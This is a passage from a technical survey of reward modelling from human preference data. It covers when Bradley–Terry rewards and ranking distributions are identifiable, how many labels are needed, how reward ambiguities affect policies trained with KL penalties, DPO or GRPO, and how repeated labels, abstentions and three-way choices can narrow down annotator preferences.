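In Xing's model, the strongest useful assumption is that attention is the same for every pair and there are no default tendencies. The log odds are then a constant times the reward gaps, so connected comparisons determine the reward up to its scale and an additive constant. The assumption must be false if the cycle condition fails, but it may also be false when the condition holds, since a constant bias towards bullet points would still satisfy the condition.

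A developer can remove some annotator tendencies, such as favoring the response shown first, by showing each pair in both orders. Suppose annotators choose response A 80% of the time when it appears first and 60% when it appears second. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.41. If position adds a fixed amount to the log odds of whichever response comes first, it cancels out of the average, 0.90, which corresponds to a 71% win rate. Switching the order can't remove the advantage a response gets from bullet points, because the bullet points move with the response. The labels are the same whether liking bullet points is a bias or a genuine preference, so the developer has to decide which it is.

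Attention is harder to control. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the options each time. A one-unit gap raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive, so the first would choose correctly 61% of the time and the second 94%. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps, so they gave information about the size of the gap that single choices did not. Using them in reward modelling would require assuming that they depend on reward gaps in a similar way when people judge text.

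Developers could solve the pooling problem by asking each person repeatedly if people did not also differ in attention. Suppose half the annotators prefer a by 1 with an attention multiplier of 2.70, and the other half prefer b by 2 with a multiplier of 0.45. Enough repeated labels would reveal each person's log odds of choosing a, which are 2.7 in the first group and −0.9 in the second. Their average favours a by 0.9, even though the mean utility of b is higher by 0.5.

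## Certifying uniqueness from a finite number of labels

The uniqueness tests for rankings need exact choice probabilities, but a developer has only a sample of labels. A sample can show that more than one distribution over rankings fits, but to show that only one fits, the developer must also assume that certain choices or rankings never occur. Uniqueness is easier to check for a Bradley–Terry reward because it depends mainly on which pairs annotators compared, which the developer knows.

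### Unique distributions lie on the boundary

With pairwise comparisons of three or more responses, several distributions always fit win rates in the interior of the linear ordering polytope, because the smallest face containing those win rates has too many corners. Win rates with a unique distribution must therefore lie on the surface, where at least one of the polytope's defining inequalities holds with equality. For three responses, this means that annotators are unanimous about some pair, or that the win rates around a cycle add up to exactly 1 or 2.

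Complete data on four or more responses have the same property. Turansick notes that the distribution is never unique when all the Block–Marschak polynomials are positive, so uniqueness requires some of them to be exactly zero. With four responses, at least six of the 32 must be zero, because each of the six nodes that contain two responses must have weight zero on at least one of its two incoming and two outgoing edges, and no two of these nodes share an edge.

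A very small change in the population can remove such zeros. If one in a million annotators in a population with a unique distribution is replaced by people whose rankings are spread evenly over all possible orders, every ranking has positive probability and the distribution is no longer unique. No sample of realistic size would reveal the change.

No statistical test can reliably certify uniqueness from a finite number of labels. Suppose a procedure declares uniqueness in at most 5% of samples from any population where several distributions fit. The probability that it declares uniqueness changes continuously with the choice probabilities, and every population where only one distribution fits has populations arbitrarily close to it where several do. The procedure must therefore declare uniqueness in at most 5% of samples even when the distribution is unique, however many labels it uses.

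A small number of labels can be enough to refute uniqueness. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, a beats b 67% of the time, b beats c 67% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time. With 50 labels on each pair, the sum around the cycle is 1.54 with a standard error of 0.11, well away from both 1 and 2, and no pair is close to unanimous. The sample therefore supports a random utility model and also shows that more than one fits.

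### No reversals in 300 labels

In the earlier example, everyone prefers a to c, 80% prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c, and only one distribution fits. Suppose the developer knows the last two figures but has only a sample of 300 labels comparing a with c, all favouring a. If 1% of annotators preferred c, such a sample would still contain no labels favouring c about 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the share who prefer c is therefore about 1%. When all N labels favour a, this limit is about 3/N, which shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero.

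If the true rate is 1%, the three rankings with c above a can make up that 1% in any proportions. The share of annotators with the ranking a, b, c can then be anything from 50% to 51%, the share with b, a, c from 19% to 20%, and the share with a, c, b from 29% to 30%. Uniqueness fails, but the labels still determine every share to within one percentage point. A sample can support this claim, which is usually more useful than a claim of exact uniqueness.

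Other zeros are much harder to confirm. With four responses a, b, c and d, the polynomial q(b, {b, c, d}) is the probability that annotators rank a first and b second. It equals b's share of choices from {b, c, d} minus its share from the full menu. Suppose 300 people choose from each menu and b gets 30% both times. The estimate is zero, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% upper limit is about 6%. Reducing that limit to 1% would take about 11,000 labels on each menu.

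A developer may assume that some rankings have zero probability, for instance those that place a wrong answer above a correct one. Chang and colleagues show how to build in such restrictions, which require one alternative to rank above another in every ranking. Any uniqueness result then depends on the assumption. The test must also allow for slips, because if annotators click the wrong button 1% of the time, 300 labels will contain about three reversals even if nobody holds a reversed ranking.

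Sampling error can also make a distribution look unique when it isn't. If the observed frequencies fall outside the polytope, the closest rationalizable point is on its surface. Suppose the true win rate is 65% for each pair around a cycle of three, so several distributions fit. With 100 labels per pair, the observed win rates add up to 2 or more in about 29% of samples, and the fitted distribution is then unique. The bootstrap in Kitamura and Stoye's *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) treats inequalities that are close to equality as equalities. That works for testing whether any distribution fits, but using it to test uniqueness would mean assuming the equalities that the test is supposed to check.

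### When a Bradley–Terry estimate is finite

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward can be unique even if the sums in the cycle condition aren't exactly zero. As long as the comparisons are connected and no win rate is 0 or 1, a small change in the win rates changes the reward only slightly. A sample can reject the claim that the model fits exactly, as Xing's bootstrap did for the Arena votes, but can't confirm it, because an exact fit requires the equations in the cycle condition to hold exactly.

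A sample may also have no finite best fit. If a beats b in all ten labels, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Butler and Whelan analyse such cases, where the estimated probabilities reach 0 or 1, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. L. R. Ford found the exact condition for a finite estimate in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses this condition as strong connectivity, which means that if an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of each comparison, the arrows lead from every response to every other. The estimate is then also unique up to a constant.

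This condition is stricter than requiring the comparisons to connect the responses. With one label on each of three pairs, it holds only if the labels form a cycle, in which case the three estimated rewards are equal. If the labels agree with a ranking, the estimated gaps between rewards are infinite.

Developers can't check Ford's condition until they see the labels, so *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) derives conditions under which it will probably hold. Lopsided pairs need the most labels. If a beats b 90% of the time, ten labels will all favour a in about 35% of samples. If a wins 99% of the time, 100 labels will all favour a in about 37% of samples.

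Neural reward models still give finite scores in these cases, because they share parameters across prompts and training stops after a few passes through the data. The size of a reward gap may therefore depend partly on when training stops. In *ResponseRank*'s experiments on the MultiPref dataset, a Bradley–Terry model predicted held-out labels better after two passes, but did better on a separate benchmark after three.

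### Margins and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues bound the error of a fitted reward, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the developer's class of reward functions includes the true one. The fit orders two responses correctly whenever its error in the gap between them is smaller than the true gap, or margin. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs in the correct order is therefore at least

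(share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − (mean squared error of the estimated gaps) / k².

The second term limits how many pairs can have an error of k or more. If 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.01, at least 90% − 4% = 86% of pairs are in the correct order.

The bound on the mean squared error is proportional to 1/λ, where λ measures connectivity. λ is the smallest value of a ratio calculated for every pair of candidate reward functions. The numerator is the pair's average squared disagreement about the gaps in the training comparisons, and the denominator is the variance, within prompts, of the difference between their scores on the test responses. λ is low if two reward functions can agree about nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree a lot about the test responses.

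The simplest case is a fixed list of responses with a separate reward for each. Suppose a developer has 900 labels for ten responses of similar quality. If annotators compare all 45 pairs 20 times each, every estimated gap in reward has a standard error of about 0.2. If they compare only neighbours in a chain, 100 times each, the standard error is still 0.2 between neighbours but 0.6 between the two ends. The second design has about a twentieth of the connectivity λ of the first, but its average squared error is only 3.7 times as large, because λ reflects the worst case.

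To measure connectivity on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions:

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
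| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with many safety comparisons have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. But PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and four datasets are too few to establish much of a pattern. The test labels also came from another reward model, not from people. The theoretical bounds contain unspecified constants, so a developer can use them to help choose between datasets but not to calculate the error of a particular reward model.

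### Labels needed when attention is low

These bounds concern the Bradley–Terry reward, not what annotators would prefer after careful thought. Suppose, in Xing's model, that the attention multiplier is α and there is no default tendency, and that we only want to know whether the considered reward gap is δ or −δ. To keep the probability of a wrong answer at or below e in both cases, any method needs at least

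2(1 − 2e)² / [αδ × tanh(αδ/2)]

independent labels, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

For a gap of 1 and a 5% error rate, the lower bound is 4 labels with full attention (α = 1). With α = 0.1, annotators choose the better response only 52.5% of the time, and the lower bound is 325. The true requirements are higher. A majority vote, the best possible rule here, needs 11 labels in the first case and about 1,080 in the second, roughly a hundred times as many.

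A developer can't work out from the labels how many are needed, because they reveal only the product of attention and the reward gap. If attention might be zero, no number of labels is enough. If annotators have a default tendency towards the worse response, more labels may only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

### Labels per pair in public datasets

Few preference datasets have anything like 300 labels on a pair. *ResponseRank* describes a single label per comparison as typical of large-scale RLHF. Halpern and colleagues needed datasets with several labels per pair to train their ensembles, and used these four:

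| Dataset | Labels per pair | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Two crowdworkers and two domain experts |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 on average | People who rated each response for helpfulness |
| Reddit TL;DR | 1 for most pairs; 7.56 on average in a subset of 3,217 pairs | People who compared two summaries |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | Reward models, not people |

Even four labels provide little evidence about one pair. If annotators are evenly split, all four will favour a given response 6.25% of the time, so a unanimous vote doesn't establish at the 5% level that most people prefer it. Many developers also discard what little information they have about disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that standard methods reduce a split vote to one majority label, which makes a 3–1 vote look the same as a 4–0 vote. In their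 experiments, Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels gave larger reward gaps than models trained on vote shares.

Researchers who need win rates for other datasets may have to get them from a model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calculates preference probabilities from reward models' scores for PKU-SafeRLHF and the Skywork preference data, and from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback.

With one label per pair, nobody observes a win rate. The reward model infers it from labels on other pairs that its network treats as similar, usually from other prompts. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, each with a long and a short answer and one label, and 700 of the labels favour the long answer. At least two populations could produce this result:

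- For every prompt, 70% of annotators prefer the long answer.
- For 700 of the prompts, everyone prefers the long answer, and for the other 300, everyone prefers the short one.

A reward model that can detect only length scores the long answer 0.85 higher in both populations. That difference is correct for every prompt in the first population and for none in the second. A second label on each pair would distinguish the two populations, because it would match the first label 58% of the time in the first population and every time in the second.

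Checking the model's calibration wouldn't distinguish the two populations. *How Humans Help LLMs* calibrates its preference probabilities by grouping pairs with similar predictions and comparing each prediction with the share of labels in its group. Here, a prediction of 70% matches the labels in both populations.

Scores for responses that nobody has compared depend even more on the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes such extrapolation as "learned rather than observed". Any certificate for a reward model trained on single labels therefore depends on an assumption about which prompts and responses are alike. A developer can test part of this assumption by collecting many labels on a random sample of new pairs and comparing the observed win rates with the predicted ones.

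### What to report about a reward model

A report on a reward model should state:

- whether any claim of uniqueness concerns the distribution over rankings, the reward under a particular link function, or mean utility;
- the number of prompts, responses per prompt, labels per pair and labels per annotator, with the spread as well as the average;
- who or what produced the labels, and how the developer handled ties and split votes;
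- how the developer chose the pairs, whether they connect all the responses to each prompt, and how many closed loops they form;
- the link function and noise scale, and how much the rewards change under another plausible link;
- the result of a test of the cycle condition, or the fact that the data contain too few loops for one;
- whether the labels alone give a finite estimate, and if not, which penalty or stopping rule limits the reward gaps;
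- every choice or ranking that the developer assumes never occurs, with the number of labels behind the assumption and the highest rate they allow;
- the error in predicted win rates on new prompts with repeated labels, shown separately for close and lopsided pairs;
- the assumptions about attention, default tendencies and differences between annotators that connect the reward to what people value.

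## Which ambiguities change the trained policy

Two different rewards can train exactly the same language model, and then nobody needs to know which of them is correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for this. Let f(r) be the data that a reward r would produce, such as the win rate for every pair. Let g(r) be whatever the developer wants to compute from r, such as the policy that training on it produces. The data are sufficient for that use if, for all rewards r₁ and r₂,

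f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

Anything the data leave open is then harmless for that use, though it may be harmful for another.

### The optimal policy under a penalty

Developers usually train a policy π to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the language model as it was before this stage. For a prompt x, the objective is

(average of r(x, y) under π) − τ × KL(π, π_ref),

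where τ is the penalty weight and KL(π, π_ref) is the average under π of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. As Liu and colleagues set out, the optimal policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero if π = π* and negative otherwise.

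If we add a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt, both the numerator and Z(x) grow by the factor exp(c(x)/τ), so the policy stays the same. It therefore makes no difference that comparisons can't show whether a mortgage answer deserves a higher score than a poem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation. It replaces each reward gap with

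r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = τ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − τ log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)],

where Z(x) no longer appears.

The scale of the reward affects the trained policy only through the ratio r/τ, where τ is the penalty weight, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. In the earlier example, a 73% win rate meant a reward gap of 1.0 under the logistic link and 0.61 under the normal one. If the reference model writes the two responses equally often and τ is 1, training with the gap of 1.0 raises the better response's probability to 73%, while training with the gap of 0.61 raises it to only 65%. Lowering τ to 0.61 for the smaller gap restores the 73%. A developer who tries several penalty weights and keeps the one that works best doesn't need to know the scale, but one who copies a weight from another project might.

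No single τ removes the whole difference between the two links, but the remaining difference is often small. If the developer adjusts τ so that the two policies match on a pair with a 70% win rate, they still differ slightly on a pair with a 99% win rate, where one writes the better response 99% of the time and the other 98%.

Some training algorithms remove the reward's scale automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that shifting or rescaling the reward then leaves the training signal unchanged, so doubling the reward no longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when the reward is a sum of several rewards, rescaling one of them can still change how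 the algorithm ranks responses.

The formula describes the end point of training, but two rewards that order responses identically can also differ in how quickly they train the model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward across the initial model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Training is therefore slow if a reward barely separates the model's usual responses, even if it orders every pair correctly. Training on such a reward can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that orders most pairs wrongly.

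### Increasing transformations of the reward

Some uses of a reward function depend only on how it ranks the responses. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. When ties are negligible, this multiplies the probability of a response y by n × C(y)^(n−1), where C(y) is the probability that y scores higher than another response from the same model (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *InfAlign*). With n = 4, a response that beats 90% of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one that beats half of them becomes half as likely. An increasing transformation of the reward doesn't change C, so it doesn't change these probabilities.

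*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues on these grounds that a reward model needs to learn only the order. The order is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but the optimal policy under a penalty also depends on the size of the gaps. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With τ = 1, training on the Bradley–Terry reward multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. If the developer first replaces each reward with the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference answer, the order stays the same but the factor is only 1.01.

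Wang and colleagues prefer the transformed reward because people would hardly notice a difference between two responses that are both so good. However, the transformation makes the constant for each prompt matter again. Suppose the developer applies log σ directly to the raw scores. If two responses score 0 and 1, their odds change by a factor of 1.46, but adding 5 to both scores reduces that factor to 1.004. Wang and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

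An increasing transformation can also change which of two policies has the higher average reward, if at least one of them is uncertain. In the earlier example where annotators chose a over b 99% of the time and c over b 89% of the time, both links fit these win rates exactly. Compare a policy that always writes c with one that writes a or b with equal probability:

| Link | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Average for the a-or-b policy | Better policy |
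|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.60 | 0 | 2.09 | 2.30 | a or b |
| Normal | 2.33 | 0 | 1.23 | 1.16 | c |

Comparing two policies' outputs directly doesn't necessarily reveal which has the higher average reward. *AnyRank* (2026) considers three policies. The first two earn a reward of either 1 or 0, with the first earning 1 with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7. The third always earns 0.85. The third has the highest average reward, but the second beats it in 70% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the second policy highest, even with unlimited data.

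Skalse and colleagues find that annotators' comparisons can reveal more about the reward function when annotators sometimes make mistakes. Without mistakes, the comparisons would reveal only the order of the options, which is not enough to determine the best policy when actions have uncertain outcomes. With logistic noise, the frequency of mistakes also shows how much two options differ in reward. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

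The effects on three uses of a reward are:

| Change to the reward | Best of n | Order of policies by average reward | Optimal policy at a fixed τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | Same | Same | Same |
| One positive scale for all prompts | Same | Same | Changes, but a new τ can undo it |
| A different positive scale for each prompt | Same | Can change | Changes |
| An increasing non-linear transformation | Same | Can change | Usually changes |

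*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the model doesn't fit the human choices, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developer sampled for comparison. A misfit can therefore affect all three uses. In Xing's three-response example, sampling one pair more often changed which response ranked first, so even best-of-n sampling would return a different response.

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment may also matter in another. Suppose an agent's action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 2 for the outcomes have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so the agent behaves the same under both pairs. If the first outcome later becomes certain, the action is worth 0 under the first pair and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can leave a reward learned from behaviour almost unconstrained wherever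 the new environment differs from the old one.

### Trading one prompt against another

Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better poem. One developer cares more about the medical answer and another cares more about the poem, but they agree about which response to each prompt is better, so their labels are identical. Any algorithm that uses only these labels must pick the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

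The argument above is the whole proof of a theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). The theorem states that no algorithm using only ordinal data on each prompt can always select the most preferred model from those available. Ordinal data record which response is better but not by how much.

The problem would disappear if one available model gave the best response to every prompt. But a model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving one response can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher than at the start.

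They also prove exactly how much a developer needs to know. Two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x),

where a is a positive number that is the same for every prompt. The constants b(x) can take any values, but the relative scale of different prompts must be right.

The theorem assumes labels without noise, but noisy labels have win rates that could in principle supply the missing scale. If the Bradley–Terry model held with the same amount of noise on every prompt, a reward gap of 2 on one prompt would be worth two gaps of 1 on others. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that win rates measure importance. Fixing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every comparison, so a Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as about equally large. Differences in attention, as in Xing's model, cause a similar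 error, because a large improvement that few annotators notice can have the same win rate as a small but obvious one.

Even if the reward model had the right scale for every prompt, the training algorithm might discard it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the weight of each prompt, so the updates generally don't follow the gradient of the average reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, only the sign of the reward gap matters, so a gap of 100 on a medical question and a gap of 0.2 on a poem give the same training signal. Balashankar and colleagues replace the reward with C(y) so that increasing transformations of the reward don't affect training, but this also puts every prompt on the same 0 to 1 scale. Neither method provides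 evidence that the prompts are equally important.

### The evidence for cardinal feedback

Cardinal feedback measures how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. The researchers chose money because it has the same unit on every prompt. The labellers said giving an amount took about 6–10% longer than choosing a response. The researchers then trained models with a version of DPO that fits the amounts instead of the choices.

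Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could choose between whole models. The method using amounts favoured the model labellers preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which may exaggerate the difference.

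In a simulation on a standard chat dataset, a reward model's scores served as the true rewards. Training on the gaps between scores achieved about 50% more average reward than training only on which score was higher. This shows that accurate gaps are useful, but the simulation did not test whether people can supply them.

With human labels, the improvement was smaller and depended on the measure:

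| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

We would expect this pattern if the amounts shift training towards important differences and away from style. But Whitfill and Slocum report no standard errors for these figures, and both models lost nearly all their Arena-Hard comparisons. The labellers never had to pay these amounts, and in a small separate check they agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, as the method allows, also assumes that typical differences matter equally to everyone.

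### When the distribution over rankings matters

Ordinary reward-model training uses only the pairwise labels, so populations with the same win rates produce the same reward if the developer samples the pairs in the same way. When annotators split evenly on every pair of the three mortgage answers, all three get equal rewards, and training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model. This is true whichever rankings the annotators hold, so for this use it does no harm that more than one distribution over rankings fits the same win rates.

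The ambiguity matters for predicting how often each of three responses is the favourite, which pairwise comparisons could only narrow down to a range in the earlier examples. Suppose a developer can build only two versions of a chatbot, each with its own style of answer, and let users choose between them. If half the users rank the answers a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, versions that give a and c provide everyone with their favourite, while versions that give a and b leave half the users with their second choice. These users split evenly on every pair, but the same splits also fit a population where the favourites are a and b, and another where they are b and c. The developer can't tell from the comparisons which two versions to build.

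Choices from all three answers would settle this, because all the distributions over rankings that fit choices from every menu predict the same favourites, even when more than one distribution fits. Those distributions can still differ in how one person's choices from different menus are related, as Fishburn's two populations do. This matters if a developer uses someone's past choices to personalise later answers.

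## Collecting data that narrows down the reward

Choices from three responses can show which one people like best, but other gaps in pairwise data call for other additions. Suppose annotators split 50–50 between responses a and b. A developer could treat the disagreement as noise, train different models for different users, or rewrite the question. The best option depends on the reason for the split, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that more votes of the same kind can't reveal it. At least three populations would produce the same vote:

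- Every annotator wavers, choosing a half the time and b half the time.
- Half the annotators always choose a, and the other half always choose b.
- Nobody prefers either response, but the form requires an answer, so people pick at random.

### Repeated labels and the option to abstain

Call an annotator's probability of choosing a, minus their probability of choosing b, their lead for a. Saravanan and colleagues describe each pair of responses with three numbers:

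- m, the average lead across annotators;
- v, the variance of the lead between annotators, which they call persistent disagreement;
- h, how often annotators have no strict preference, because they see a tie, can't compare the responses or would rather not answer.

Single votes determine only m, because the share choosing a is (1 + m)/2. The other two numbers can take any non-negative values that satisfy

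h ≤ 1 − |m| and v ≤ 1 − h − m².

If 70% of annotators choose a, then m is 0.4. They might have no preference up to 60% of the time. Even if they always have a preference, v can be anything from 0 to 0.84. It is 0 if each annotator chooses a 70% of the time, and 0.84 if 70% of annotators always choose a and the other 30% never do.

Asking the same people twice determines v. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for one annotator's two labels, with +1 for a and −1 for b. Then

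v = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = (average of Y₁Y₂) − m².

This works because an annotator's two labels are independent once we fix the annotator, so their product averages to the square of that person's lead. An equivalent but easier way to calculate persistent disagreement, v, is to take twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator disagrees with themselves. With a 70–30 vote, two annotators disagree 42% of the time. If annotators contradict themselves only 12% of the time, v is 2 × (0.42 − 0.12) = 0.6, so most of the disagreement comes from differences between people.

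Giving annotators an option to abstain determines h, which is then the share of annotators who use it. Repeating questions can't determine h, because the answers of someone who tosses a coin each time look the same as those of someone who wavers. A developer who wants all three numbers still needs to repeat questions, because abstentions can't determine v.

Suppose the developer's action depends on whether v and h exceed certain thresholds, and both are at least 0.1 away from them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that about 61,000 single labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 960 labels with an option to abstain are then enough to get one comparison right with 95% probability. These figures are very conservative. In the paper's simulations, 512 single labels per comparison and at most 64 of each other kind were enough to choose the right action reliably.

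The formulas depend on how annotators behave. People who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, which makes persistent disagreement look larger than it is. If people without a preference usually pick the longer response instead of choosing either response with equal probability, even m no longer measures preference alone. A high v also doesn't show that people have different values, because some may have read the instructions differently.

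### How many repeats mean utility requires

Repeated labels from the same person can also help estimate mean utility, which single labels don't capture because the logistic curve flattens out at large utility gaps. With enough labels from one person on one pair, an analyst can estimate that person's log odds, convert them into a utility gap, and average the gaps across people.

Aiyer and Shao calculate how many repeats this takes. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person's log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in utility times a known constant, which is the same for everyone. Let Δ be the smallest difference in mean utility between any two options. Even with the best method, the number of repeats per person and task must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ). Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore adds about as many repeats as reducing it from 0.01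 to 0.001. The number of people still has to grow roughly as 1/Δ².

The obvious method is to find the best-fitting utility gap for each person within the permitted range, then average these gaps. It needs far more repeats, in proportion to 1/Δ². If someone's true gap is the largest permitted, their estimate can be too low but never too high, so averaging over more people doesn't cancel the errors.

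A better method uses the sums H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H₀ = 0. If W of a person's d labels favour a, it estimates their utility gap as

(H_W − H_{d−W}) / β.

If p is the person's probability of choosing a, the average of H_W − H_{d−W} is exactly the first d terms of the series

log[p/(1 − p)] = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, which is why so few repeats are enough.

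In the earlier population, 70% of people prefer a by 1 and 30% prefer b by 3, with β equal to 1, so the mean utility of a is 0.2 lower than that of b. With one label per person, the estimates average +0.05, which puts a ahead. The average is still slightly positive with seven labels each, turns negative with eight, and reaches −0.13 with 20.

The lower bound holds for a related reason. With d labels per person, data from even an unlimited number of people determines only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. Two populations can have the same values for all of these averages and still have mean utility gaps with opposite signs.

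Aiyer and Shao also give a method that doesn't require everyone to answer many times. It draws the number of repeats at random for each person and gives extra weight to the later ones. It needs only a constant number of repeats per person on average, between 1 and 2.24 in one set of simulations, although a few people must answer much more often. Chatbot Arena's average of fewer than three votes per user is therefore not necessarily too low, but its users rarely vote on the same comparison twice because they write their own prompts.

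The assumption of a common, known β is harder to satisfy, because people also differ in attention.

A developer could instead collect labels on each pair from every type of person. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough of this data, a method can learn the policy with the highest average utility. But they prove that no loss function that trains the language model directly, as DPO does, can both reach that policy and use the data efficiently.

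### Choices from three responses

Another approach is to ask each person only once but offer three responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study a model in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style:

r(x, y) = w · ψ(x, y).

Here ψ(x, y) lists the response's features and w lists the weights the person gives them. The weights vary from person to person, and each person chooses according to a logit model. The aim is to find the distribution of weights in the population.

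One pairwise label per person isn't enough. If half the population has weights w and the other half has the opposite weights, −w, every pair splits 50–50 whatever w is. Suppose the only feature is length, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for a short, a medium and a long answer. Choices from all three answers do depend on w:

| Weights on length | Every pair | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
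| 0 for everyone | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50–50 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The stronger people's tastes are, the fewer choose the compromise.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, proved the general result that Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models. One choice per person, from an unlimited number of people, determines the whole distribution of weights under four conditions:

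- Each menu has at least three alternatives.
- The features vary continuously in every direction around zero, though the range can be small.
- People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
- The distribution of weights has finite moments (the averages of its powers) that don't grow too fast, as is true of normal and uniform distributions.

People don't have to rank the two responses they reject. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that choices from every menu can fit several distributions over rankings, because it also assumes logit noise and uses data on how choices change as the features change. Binary features, such as whether a response has a bulleted list, don't meet the condition that features vary continuously. The theorem also assumes the features are known, whereas a reward model has to learn them.

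A developer who wants only mean utility may not need the whole distribution. Under the same linear model, the developer can estimate the average weights from pairs of very similar responses, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. If two responses differ by a small amount ε in one feature, the win rate is about 1/2 + ε × (average weight)/4. These comparisons give a weak signal, so the estimate needs many labels. If the average reward gap is 0.1, the win rate is about 52.5%, and it takes around 1,600 labels for the lead over 50% to reach twice its standard error.

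Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice among phrases describing character traits. An algorithm then sorted people into likely types and trained a language model for each type. The figures show how often the best of these models agreed with each personality on test pairs:

| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
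|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
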